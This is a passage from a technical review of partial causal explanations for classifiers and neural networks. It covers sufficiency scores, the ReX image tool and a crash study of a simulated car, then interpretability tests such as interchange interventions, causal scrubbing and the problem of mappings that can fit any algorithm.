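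We can at least use logs of real messages to estimate how incomplete a list of contexts is. Suppose we sort 10,000 messages by type and find 50 types that occur only once. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next message is of a new type is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. We can treat this 0.5% like the probability ε reserved for unlisted mechanisms, so a sufficiency score of 0.98 for the types we have seen becomes a range of about 0.975 to 0.98. The estimate depends on how finely we divide messages into types, and it assumes that future messages come from the same source as the logged ones.

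## Finding a small set of input features that suffices for the output

Sampling can score a candidate explanation, but someone still has to find a good one. Most search methods look for a smallest set of input features that, when kept at their actual values, preserves the output with high probability while the other features change. For a picture labelled "cat", the set might be the pixels that show the ears. The methods differ mainly in how they vary the other features, which amounts to choosing a context distribution and affects which features they select.

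### The same aim under different distributions

Wäldchen and colleagues, whose hardness results appear above, call a set S of features δ-relevant for an input x if

Pr(f(y) = f(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

Here f is the classifier, y is a random input, and y_S = x_S means that y agrees with x on the features in S. Every other feature takes each of its possible values with equal probability, independently of the rest. The left-hand side is then the sufficiency score β when K contains all inputs with equal weights. The definition has no necessity condition.

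Suppose the message filter has flagged a message with a link, an unknown sender and no banned word. With equal weights, fixing the link keeps the flag with probability 0.75, and so does fixing the sender. Under the original mix of messages, the probability was 0.82 for the link and 0.55 for the sender, a large difference that disappears with equal weights.

Fixing more features can also lower the probability. If we fix the absence of a banned word as well as the link, the flag depends entirely on the sender, and the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.50. This makes it hard to confirm that a set is minimal. If we start with all the features and drop them one at a time for as long as the probability stays at or above δ, we can end with a set that isn't minimal. Suppose a light is on if two dials are both at position 1 or if neither is, and each dial has three positions. Both dials are now at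 1. Fixing both keeps the light on for certain, while fixing only one keeps it on with probability 1/3. At δ = 0.5 we therefore can't drop either dial, even though fixing neither gives a probability of 5/9, which meets the threshold.

Izza and colleagues use this procedure for decision trees and other simple models. They report that the sets it finds usually have no smaller subset that also suffices. The difficulty does not arise at δ = 1, because a set that guarantees the output still guarantees it when we fix more features.

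Weighting all possible images equally is a poor choice because nearly all of them look like static. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) instead fill in the missing features from a model of the data. They consider two scores. The same-decision probability is the chance that the classifier makes its original decision when the other features are sampled from the model, given the fixed ones. The expected prediction is the average probability the classifier assigns to the label over the same samples.

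The same-decision probability ignores confidence, so a prediction barely above the decision threshold counts as much as one of 0.99. It is also harder to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the set of at most k features with the highest expected prediction, and break ties in favour of the set that is more common in the data. A high expected prediction also guarantees a minimum same-decision probability:

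same-decision probability > (EP − T) / (U − T).

EP is the expected prediction, T is the decision threshold and U is the highest prediction possible with these features fixed. The bound holds because EP is an average in which every input with a different decision has a prediction below T, and every other input has a prediction of at most U. If T is 0.5, U is 1 and EP is 0.9, the classifier keeps its decision with probability above 0.8.

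An older tool, Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), makes random changes to the original input and looks for features that, when left unchanged, preserve the output in a chosen share of the changed versions. Wang and colleagues ran it with a target of 95% on 50 images of handwritten 3s and 5s. When they filled in the pixels outside each set from their data model, the sets from Anchors preserved the decision with an average probability of only 0.66. Their method reached 0.86 with sets of the same size and 0.99 with ten pixels. The test favours their method, which optimises for the distribution they used to measure success. On census data with 11 features, Anchors reached 0.98 with about two features. Guaranteeing the decision on that data took 4.3 features on average.

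| Method | How the features outside the set vary |
|---|---|
| δ-relevant sets | Every value is equally likely, independently of the other features |
| Anchors | Random changes to the input being explained |
| Probabilistic sufficient explanations | Values typical of data that share the fixed features |
| ReX (described below) | All take a single masking colour |

Filling in typical values has the same drawback as conditional replacement, described earlier. A sofa can seem to suffice for the output "cat" because the data model often adds a cat when it fills in the rest of the image.

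### When sufficiency makes a necessity check unnecessary

None of these methods separately tests necessity, meaning whether one of the stated facts is part of an actual cause. Theorem 1 of Chockler and Halpern gives conditions under which a full explanation doesn't need that test. It assumes the black-box model described earlier, in which the features don't affect each other, every combination of their values occurs in some context, and nothing else directly influences the output. It also assumes that some combination of feature values would change the output. Under these conditions, the stated facts are a sufficient cause of the output if they and the output are true, setting them produces the output in every context, and no smaller subset of them does so. The necessity test isn't needed because, as in the earlier cat example, if the ears guarantee the label, any change that removes the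 label must alter the ears.

This reasoning fails for partial explanations. For example, if a message has a link, a known sender and a banned word, the smallest change that prevents the flag removes the banned word and leaves the link in place. This is possible because a link doesn't guarantee a flag when the sender is known. Chockler and Halpern note that a version of the theorem would hold, with α = β, if the same contexts satisfied both the necessity and the sufficiency condition, but the contexts can differ.

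Their second theorem provides a test for α that takes less computation. In each context where the stated facts and the output are true, we try changing only the stated facts. If some change removes the output, at least one of these facts is part of an actual cause. The share of contexts in which this happens is a lower bound on the true necessity score, and computing it requires no search through the other features. For the link, this share is 0.36 / 0.41 = 0.878, while the true score is 0.976. The test misses messages with all three features, because preventing the flag in those messages requires removing the link and the banned word together.

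For a single yes-or-no fact, this lower estimate equals Pearl's "probability of necessity". His "probability of sufficiency" is the share of contexts without the fact or the output in which adding the fact would produce the output. For the link, that share is 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.80.

The problem with Mothilal and colleagues' stricter rule, which requires a whole actual cause in every context, gets worse as the number of redundant features grows. In Chockler and Halpern's example, three people decide independently whether to vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. As with the matches in the either-match forest, A's vote guarantees the result and is always part of a cause, but it is a whole cause only when nobody else votes for the candidate. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, the necessity scores are as follows.

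| Explanation of the win | α, part of a cause is enough | α, whole cause required |
|---|---|---|
| A voted | 1 | 1/4 |
| A and B voted | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, B and C voted | 1 | 1 |

The sufficiency score is 1 in every row, so under the stricter rule only the list of all three voters counts as a full explanation. With 20 voters, a full explanation would have to list all 20, although any one of them guarantees the result. The same happens with a classifier that outputs 1 if any of several pixels is on.

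### How ReX searches an image

ReX, the program Chanchal and colleagues used to compare masking colours, looks for sufficient sets of pixels without access to the network's internals. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes how it ranks pixels by their degree of responsibility for the label.

A pixel's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other pixels that we have to cover before covering this one changes the label. Covering any or all of those k pixels without this one must leave the label unchanged. If covering a pixel alone changes the label, its responsibility is 1. If no such set of other pixels exists, its responsibility is 0. In the election, if all three people vote for the candidate, each vote has responsibility 1/3. Chockler and colleagues call the k other pixels a "witness", but these pixels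 are covered, whereas the variables in AC2's witness set stay at their actual values.

Computing responsibility exactly would mean testing every set of pixels. ReX approximates it by starting with large regions:

1. It splits the image at random into four regions.
2. It covers every combination of regions and runs the network on each resulting picture. Apart from the original and the fully covered image, there are 14 of these.
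3. It computes each region's responsibility from the results.
4. It splits promising regions into four again and repeats the test. If the label needs two regions together, ReX leaves one visible while it divides the other, then swaps them. It stops when a region has fewer than 10 pixels, when all four parts have the same responsibility, or when no combination gives the label.
5. It repeats the process from other random splits, 20 in total by default. It spreads each region's responsibility evenly over its pixels and averages the results.
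6. It starts with a fully covered image and uncovers the pixels one by one, from the highest responsibility to the lowest, until the network gives the original label. The uncovered pixels are the explanation.

Suppose a picture shows a cat's face at the top left, its tail at the bottom left and its paws at the bottom right. The network labels the picture "cat" if the face is visible, or if the tail and paws are both visible. Nine of the 14 covered pictures keep the label. The face matters only after we cover the tail or the paws, so its responsibility is 1/2. The tail and the paws each matter only after we cover the face, so they also get 1/2. The top right corner never matters, so it gets 0. With the default settings, ReX then divides the smallest combination that kept the label, which is the face.

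Chockler and colleagues also discuss an image that gets its label only when two regions are both visible, and they give each region a responsibility of 0.5. Their formula gives each region 1, because covering either one changes the label. Anyone using the numbers for more than ranking should check how the program computes them.

The number of runs ReX needs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas an exact search would need exponentially many. ReX needs fewer runs because it makes several approximations. It assumes that important pixels lie in important regions, so it could overlook an important pixel surrounded by irrelevant ones, though Chockler and colleagues say they haven't seen this in practice. It also never goes back to remove pixels that turned out to be unnecessary, so its final set may not be minimal, although the set always gives the right label when everything else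 is covered.

A more serious gap is that the final test uses only one of the contexts in K. Chockler and colleagues define K as all the ways of covering parts of the image, with equal probabilities, but the test only covers everything outside the set. This would be enough if uncovering more of the original picture never lost the label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* gives a counterexample. The network labelled a whole picture "ladybug", and a tiny set of its pixels was enough for that label, but uncovering a few more pixels changed the label to a young newt. (The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.)

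A set that ReX returns can therefore fail in other contexts in its own K. Estimating the set's sufficiency score requires running the network on random partial coverings of the input that leave the set visible.

### How well ReX performs

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on the image classifiers ResNet50, ConvNext and a vision transformer (ViT). They used the photograph collections ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and ECSSD, and a set of ImageNet pictures with black patches added. They compared ReX with eight other tools on ResNet50 and seven on the other classifiers. Those tools only rank pixels, so the researchers applied step 6 to each ranking to get a sufficient set. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet picture that these sets take up. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients need some access to the network's internals, while the others only need to run the network.

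| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX found the smallest sets in all 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. It took about six seconds per image, compared with about four for Grad-CAM once the time for step 6 is included.

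The other measures gave mixed results. On one, which tracks how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels appear in ranked order, ReX scored highest on all four datasets for ResNet50 and on three for ConvNext, but LIME beat it on all four for the ViT. The paper's claim that ReX outperforms other black-box tools on standard measures is therefore too strong. For ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC, 64% of the pixels in ReX's sets lay inside the object's hand-drawn outline, while no other tool exceeded 33%. On ECSSD, at least one other tool beat ReX for each classifier.

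A set's small size is also a weak sign of its quality. ReX's set for one picture of a ladybug covered 0.03% of the image, or about 15 pixels at 224 by 224. Nobody could recognise a ladybug from so few pixels, and the model may not give the patch the same label when it appears in an ordinary photograph.

Unlike photographs, logical formulas have known correct explanations to compare with. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* describes tests on random formulas with 3 to 10 yes-or-no variables. The researchers trained a small network to compute each formula without error, then compared each tool's ranking of the variables with their exact degrees of responsibility.

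If each variable appears only once in a formula, two passes are enough to compute responsibility exactly. The message filter's rule, (A ∧ B) ∨ C, is such a formula. For a message with all three features, the first pass finds the smallest number of changes that would alter each part, which is one for A ∧ B and one for C. The second pass works back from the output to the features. Because A ∧ B and C are both true, one has to become false before the other can affect the output, so every feature has k = 1 and responsibility 1/2. For formulas that repeat variables, the researchers had to try every combination.

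They tested B-ReX, a version of ReX for this kind of data, and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, to measure how far each tool's answer was from the exact one. The table gives the averages for formulas with ten variables.

| Tool | Formulas with only "and" and "or" | Formulas that also use "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
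| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX leads partly because the tools were scored on how well they estimate responsibility, and only B-ReX was designed to do that. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the output when we add it to every possible combination of the others, so it can differ from responsibility without being wrong. B-ReX could also set variables to a third value, "unassigned", an advantage it would lack on images, which have no equally neutral replacement. In a separate test, Saliency still beat B-ReX on a formula that joined two "exclusive or" terms with "and". Its top-ranked features exactly matched the relevant ones 77% of the time, compared with 64% for B-ReX.

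### Keeping the label without the confidence

A set of pixels can keep the label while the network's confidence in it falls sharply. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations* describes a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient set that ReX found kept this label with a confidence of only 0.04. This can happen because every label, including the top one, can have a low probability on a mostly blank picture.

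Kelly and Chockler therefore define several kinds of explanation for one image:

- A sufficient explanation gives the original label when everything else is covered.
- A necessary explanation changes the label when we cover it and leave everything else visible.
- A complete explanation does both.
- A δ-complete explanation is complete and also reaches at least δ times the original confidence.
- A 1-complete explanation is complete and has exactly the original confidence, which in practice means a match to four decimal places.

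The necessary explanation applies a but-for test to one picture, so it doesn't give the necessity score α, which is a proportion calculated over many contexts.

For the washbasin, the δ-complete set had a confidence of about 0.76, higher than the whole photograph's. Covering it changed the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, the program had to add pixels until the set covered 82% of the image. The added pixels lowered the confidence even though the network labelled them "washbasin" on their own. Explaining why the confidence was 0.6 may therefore require most of the picture, even when a small part can explain the label.

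On average across three classifiers and three datasets, ReX needed about 4% of the image for a sufficient set and LIME about 14%. For a 1-complete set, which has to reproduce the exact confidence, they needed 53% and 54%, and Grad-CAM needed 59%. The choice of tool therefore matters much less for 1-complete sets. A report of a sufficient set should give its confidence alongside that of the whole image.

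### Several explanations for one output

Many images contain more than one sufficient set. In a photograph of starfish, Chockler and colleagues found four areas of high responsibility, each of which gave a separate explanation of the label "starfish". In a picture of a bus with a person in front of it, the rear tyre was enough for "bus", and so was the front tyre together with a small piece of the rear one. The definitions treat such sets as equally valid, and when a program outputs only one, which one it outputs may depend on how it first split the image at random.

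Having several sufficient sets in one image affects a common quality test, which covers the highest-ranked pixels first and gives a better score the faster the model's confidence falls. If an image has four sufficient sets, covering one leaves three others that can still produce the label. Chockler and colleagues argue that a poor score can therefore reflect the image and not the explanation. The argument is sound, but it also serves as an excuse for ReX, which does worse on this test than several other tools. It would be more convincing if the test were repeated on images with only one sufficient set.

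Redundant sets matter most to someone who wants to prevent an output. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) study crashes of a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. They treat the network as a black box and use two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, which helps engineers create more examples of a rare failure. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the original track changes the outcome, which suggests how to avoid the crash.

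In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone would not cause the crash. An engineer who found only the first sufficient set might remove obstacle 3 and expect that to prevent the crash.

To find necessary sets, Yaacov and colleagues remove random groups of obstacles in 50 simulations, estimate each obstacle's responsibility, and then remove obstacles from the highest-ranked down until the outcome changes. They then look among the removed obstacles for a smaller set whose removal also changes the outcome. They tested this on 15 track designs in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles, and didn't allow the program to remove the obstacle that the car hit. The method always needed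 fewer simulations than trying sets in order of size, but the reduction varied. On one track with 19 obstacles, the average fell from 3,169 simulations to 2,305, and on another only from 340 to 324.

They then used the necessary sets to find small changes to a track that avoid the crash. With 400 simulations per crash, their changes were smaller than DeCaF's in almost every setting. DeCaF is an existing method that learns from earlier successes and failures. In the simpler simulator, random search also avoided the original crash every time, so the benefit there was a smaller change, not a higher success rate.

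In this work, a crash into a different obstacle counts as a changed outcome, so removing a necessary set may only change which obstacle the car hits. Explaining how to drive safely would require defining the outcome to be explained as "the car crashes" instead of "the car crashes into obstacle 6".

### Causal links between features

ReX and the driving study both assume that changing one feature leaves the others alone. This assumption is reasonable for obstacles in a simulator, which one can move separately, and for pixels in an image file. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail for tabular data and for measurements such as spectra.

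Suppose a lender's system refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of their income, and its inputs include both income and the ratio of debt to income. A tool that varies these inputs independently can raise the income while keeping the ratio fixed. The system still refuses the applicant, so the tool labels income irrelevant and reports only the ratio. But for a real applicant, a higher income would lower the ratio and could lead to approval. In a causal model that includes the effect of income on the ratio, income is an actual cause of the refusal.

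The tool's answer correctly describes how the system processes a row of data, but it could mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change. Chockler and Halpern wrote in 2024 that none of the existing approaches seemed to handle such links between features. Even when ignoring the links does no harm, a tool may reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In the earlier example of two pixels, where the first disables the second, the label is "active" if either is on. A tool that ignores this link still names the first pixel correctly, because the second is off in the picture it receives. But it would miss that if the first pixel had been off, the second would have come on and the label would still have been "active".

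## Explaining a network's internal computation on part of its inputs

Two programs can both add three numbers correctly even if one starts with the first two numbers and the other with the last two. Tests of input features can't distinguish these programs because their outputs always match, so we have to intervene inside the programs.

Researchers often use causal abstraction to explain a neural network's internal computation. They write a simple algorithm, treat it as a causal model, and match each of its variables to a part of the network. If interventions on the algorithm always have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. For a trained network, the effects usually don't match perfectly, so the algorithm only partly explains how the network works.

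### Swapping activity between inputs

A Stanford AI Lab introduction to the method uses a small network that adds three numbers without error. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers, stores their sum, S, and then adds the third. Suppose we think part of the network, L, holds S.

The test is called an interchange intervention, or swap. For the input [1, 3, 5], the algorithm computes S = 4 and outputs 9. For [4, 5, 6], it computes S = 9 and outputs 15. If we run it on [1, 3, 5] again but set S to 9, the value from the other input, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14. We then do the same to the network, running it on [1, 3, 5] but replacing the activity in L with L's activity on [4, 5, 6]. If the network outputs 14, we have some evidence that L holds the partial sum.

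The table shows that one swap is not enough. It gives the output for [1, 3, 5] after we copy L's activity from one of two other inputs.

| What L holds | Output after copying from [4, 5, 6] | Output after copying from [2, 2, 6] |
|---|---|---|
| First number plus second | 14 | 9 |
| Second number plus third | 12 | 9 |
| First number only | 12 | 10 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 10 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 | 9 |

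An output of 12 in the middle column fits two different hypotheses, and an output of 9 in the last column fits three. Researchers therefore try many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts) / (all swaps tested).

A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have a low IIA for a given algorithm, because it may reach its answers in another way.

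Networks rarely keep each quantity in its own neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two answers. An earlier study found no group of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but found a match after rotating the coordinates of a layer's activity. A rotation describes the same activity along new directions, each of which mixes many neurons, just as you can describe a position on a map by its distance to the north-east instead of to the north.

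Distributed alignment search learns the rotation through training, which adjusts the directions until swaps along them give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because this training favors directions that raise the IIA, the IIA means little unless it is measured on swaps that were not used in training.

### What an accuracy of 70% means

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied this method to GPT-2 small in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained the model further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then tested seven hypotheses about what each of its 12 layers holds: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

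Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. Between those layers, every hypothesis except the total was partly right. Among the sums of two numbers, the first plus the second had the highest IIA. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use the first number but not the third when it processes the second.

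The hypothesis that a layer holds the total had perfect IIA in every layer, but it is trivial because it doesn't cover the intermediate steps. Copying everything relevant to the answer from one input to another produces the first input's answer.

Pîslar and colleagues ask how to read a score such as 70%. It could mean that the algorithm is mostly right, or that it gives a completely misleading picture of the network. With 1,000 inputs, both are possible:

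- The network follows the algorithm exactly on 837 inputs, and every swap that involves one of the other 163 fails. The IIA is then 0.837², or 70%.
- Each swap has a 70% chance of success, whichever inputs it involves. The IIA is again 70%, but the largest set of inputs within which every swap succeeds typically has only about 15 members.

We also need to know how often a swap would succeed by accident. If L has no effect on the output, a swap leaves the network's answer unchanged, which counts as a success whenever the algorithm also predicts no change. For the sum of the first two numbers, this happens in about 7% of swaps, so an IIA of 70% would be far above chance.

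In another task, Pîslar and colleagues had GPT-2 small evaluate logical expressions such as "not ((not True) and False)". If the algorithm's stored variable is the first truth value, replacing it changes the predicted answer only a quarter of the time, because the replacement is the same as the original in half of all swaps, and the other truth value alone determines the answer in half of the rest. A part of the network with no effect on the output would therefore score about 75%, so an IIA of 70% would be no evidence for the algorithm.

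### Different algorithms for different inputs

Some early work looked for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm passes every swap. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, since a single failed swap excludes an input. They propose assigning different inputs to different algorithms and call the result a combined model.

In their example, the network adds the first two numbers first if the first number is at most 3, and the last two first if it is 4, 5 or 6. For larger first numbers, the combined model uses the trivial algorithm, which adds all three at once. It thus makes a claim about intermediate steps for 60% of inputs. Pîslar and colleagues call this share the strength of the explanation:

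strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm) / (all inputs).

The IIA within each group of inputs measures faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to a single non-trivial algorithm gives 100% strength but may give poor faithfulness. In the general terms of partial explanations, each algorithm in the combined model has its own context set, and the explanation includes how much of the original context set K these sets cover.

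To find the groups, they choose a minimum faithfulness λ and proceed as follows:

1. For each candidate algorithm, test every pair of inputs with a swap in each direction. Give the pair a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they do when paired with the others.
3. Go down the ranking and keep each input that leaves the average weight within the group at λ or above.
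4. Assign the largest group found for any algorithm to that algorithm, remove its inputs and repeat the process with the rest.
5. When no algorithm can take any more inputs, assign what is left to the trivial one.

One example has eight inputs, two algorithms and a λ of 0.4. The better algorithm has an average weight of only 8/28, or 0.29, over all the pairs. Keeping only five of the inputs raises the average to 0.45. The other algorithm fails on every pair among the remaining three inputs, so those three are assigned to the trivial algorithm. The resulting explanation has a strength of 5/8 and a faithfulness of 0.45.

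The procedure is greedy. It makes the best choice at each step and never goes back, so it can miss a larger group. For λ = 1, finding the largest group is the same as finding the largest set of points in a graph that are all linked to each other, which is NP-hard.

### Results on sums and logical expressions

For the sums, Pîslar and colleagues analysed layer 7, using all 1,000 possible inputs. When they required a faithfulness of at least 0.9, combined models covered more inputs than any single algorithm, but this advantage disappeared at 0.8.

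This analysis examined layer 10 on 64 logical expressions. At perfect faithfulness, single algorithms covered at most 50% of the expressions, while a combination of two covered 75%. One of the two stores the first truth value after applying any "not" directly in front of it, and the other stores whether that "not" is present. A different pair, which also allows the network to move an outer "not" inside the brackets, covered 88%, although each algorithm covered less than 50% by itself.

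The step from 50% to 75% is weaker evidence than it seems, because parts of the network that do nothing could produce it. If two expressions have the same stored value, the algorithm predicts that swapping it changes nothing, and a part that does nothing passes this test. Half of the 64 expressions have "true" as the stored value, so they form a group with perfect faithfulness. Of the remaining 32, half contain the first "not", so another part that does nothing can be matched to the second algorithm and add 16 more, for a total of 48 out of 64, or 75%.

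The parts that Pîslar and colleagues found probably have some relevant effect, since every algorithm had an IIA of at least 80% over all the expressions, slightly more than the 75% expected by chance. The 88% is also more than irrelevant parts could reach with one group per algorithm. The sums are a better test, because at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs share the same partial sum, so an irrelevant part would reach a strength of only 10%.

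Strength is also a weak indicator of how many swaps support the explanation, because the method tests swaps only within a group. If one algorithm covers 50% of the inputs and another covers 25%, the swaps within the two groups make up 0.5² + 0.25², or about 31%, of all possible swaps.

Another problem is that the procedure returns lists of inputs without a rule for classifying new ones. In the example that groups sums by the size of the first number, a reader can tell which algorithm applies to a new sum. With only a list of 600 sums, someone would first have to find out what those sums have in common. Until then, the combined model describes the tested inputs but makes no prediction about others.

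This matters most for systems whose possible inputs can't all be listed. A set of 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs, so testing each pair in both directions takes 999,000 swaps per candidate algorithm. That is feasible for a small network, but testing every pair of possible prompts is infeasible for a chatbot. A random sample of swaps would give a good estimate of the IIA, but it wouldn't show which prompts belong together. One could test all the pairs among 200 prompts with 39,800 swaps, then look for a rule that predicts the group of a new prompt.

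### Causal scrubbing

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced an earlier test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. A swap checks whether the output changes as predicted, while causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should not affect the output if the explanation is right. If the explanation is that L holds the sum of the first two numbers, we can run the network on [1, 3, 5] with L's activity from [2, 2, 6], because both partial sums are 4. We also give the parts of the network that are irrelevant under the explanation their activity from random inputs. The network should still output 9.

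The result is usually reported as the fraction of loss recovered. The loss is the measure of error that the network learned to reduce in training:

fraction of loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss after scrubbing) / (baseline loss − original loss).

The baseline is typically the loss when the network's outputs are shuffled among the inputs. If the original loss is 1, the baseline is 5 and the scrubbed network's loss is 2.2, the explanation recovers 2.8 of the 4-point difference between the baseline and original losses, or 70%.

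This 70% is as ambiguous as an IIA of 70%, and it also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 3 instead of 5, the same scrubbed network recovers only 0.8/2, or 40%. A different dataset can change all three losses. The choice of replacement also matters, as it does for masked pixels. Activity from a real input is more natural than zeros but may carry information missing from the explanation.

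Averaging the loss can also hide mistakes. Suppose the original loss is 1 on every input, and scrubbing lowers it to 0.2 on half of them and raises it to 1.8 on the other half. The average is still 1, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss even though scrubbing changes the network's performance on every input. Pîslar and colleagues avoid this problem by recording each swap as a success or a failure, so they can also see which inputs an algorithm fails on.

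### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Both tests depend on how we match the algorithm's variables to the network's activity. A rotation is a fairly simple way to match them, but the definition of causal abstraction permits much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under some assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it if there is no limit on how complex the match can be.

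The most important assumptions are that each layer's activity still identifies the input uniquely and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activity that produces it. A complex enough mapping can then recover the input from the activity and compute whatever value the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can set the layer's activity so that the later layers give the predicted answer. The algorithm passes every test, but only because the mapping carries out the computation we wanted to find in the network.

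Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models with downloadable versions from different stages of training. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose the answer. They trained a separate neural network, whose steps can be run in reverse, to serve as the mapping.

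With this mapping, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models with random weights. It also matched Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task even after full training. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated mapping gave nearly perfect results from the start of training. Rotations came close to a perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

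The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the experiments on these untrained and unsuccessful models show a problem that goes beyond it. But the mappings did not fit every algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tried. In the task with two pairs of objects, an algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50%. They attribute this to the limited size of their mapping, since the network's activity seemed to contain the information.

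One response is to restrict the mappings. Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted mappings, such as rotations. They show why the choice of class matters with a circuit for the task with two pairs. The circuit stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but not whether the second pair matches. We can work that out from the two stored values. If we allow mappings that recombine values in this way, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. But to "set" the missing variable, we would have to change how other parts of the circuit compute their values.

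One reason to prefer rotations and other linear mappings is that later layers can easily use information stored linearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a way that no linear mapping captures. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

Another response is to test the mapping on inputs that differ from those used to find it. In the sentence task, Sutter and colleagues' mappings worked on new sentences if the names had appeared in training, but IIA was low when all the names were new. The mappings had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way of reading the model. Holding out a random tenth of the sentences would not have revealed this, because the same names would have appeared in both the training and test sets.

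Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is also useful, because if the algorithm fits random weights as well as trained ones, its score is not evidence of what the network learned. Rotations did better than the complicated mappings in this comparison, because their interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) followed the model's own performance more closely. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's task accuracy, so rotations may also add something that the model lacks. Sutter and colleagues find the pattern suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings.

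### Several explanations of one network

Many explanations can fit a network even when it computes a simple mapping. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check a large share of the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

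They first found 85 circuits that still compute XOR correctly when the rest of the network is removed. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network that passed every swap, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one place that matched an algorithm.

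XOR may be too simple to be a fair test. It has only four different inputs, apart from the random noise that the researchers added, so an explanation has few chances to fail. The same paper gives this objection some support, since networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, although the number stopped falling noticeably after four functions. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large language models needs to show why it would.

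Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in their experiments, because several tied for simplest. They also doubt that having one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an explanation.

They also consider the view that having several explanations is harmless. If we only want to predict and control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. This defence works for the kinds of intervention that someone has tested, but two explanations that place the same variable in different neurons can disagree about what happens when an engineer deletes one of those neurons. The engineer then needs to know which explanation is right.

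### Matching each step of the computation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activity at each layer, over a stated set of inputs. For example, if a network sums a list of numbers by adding the first two first, an algorithm that starts with the last two is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

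By this standard, a high IIA is better evidence than matching outputs, because a swap tests an intermediate value. But a swap usually tests one location at a time, and only by its effect on the final output. An algorithm could pass at layer 7 and still misdescribe how the network computed the value in layers 1 to 6.

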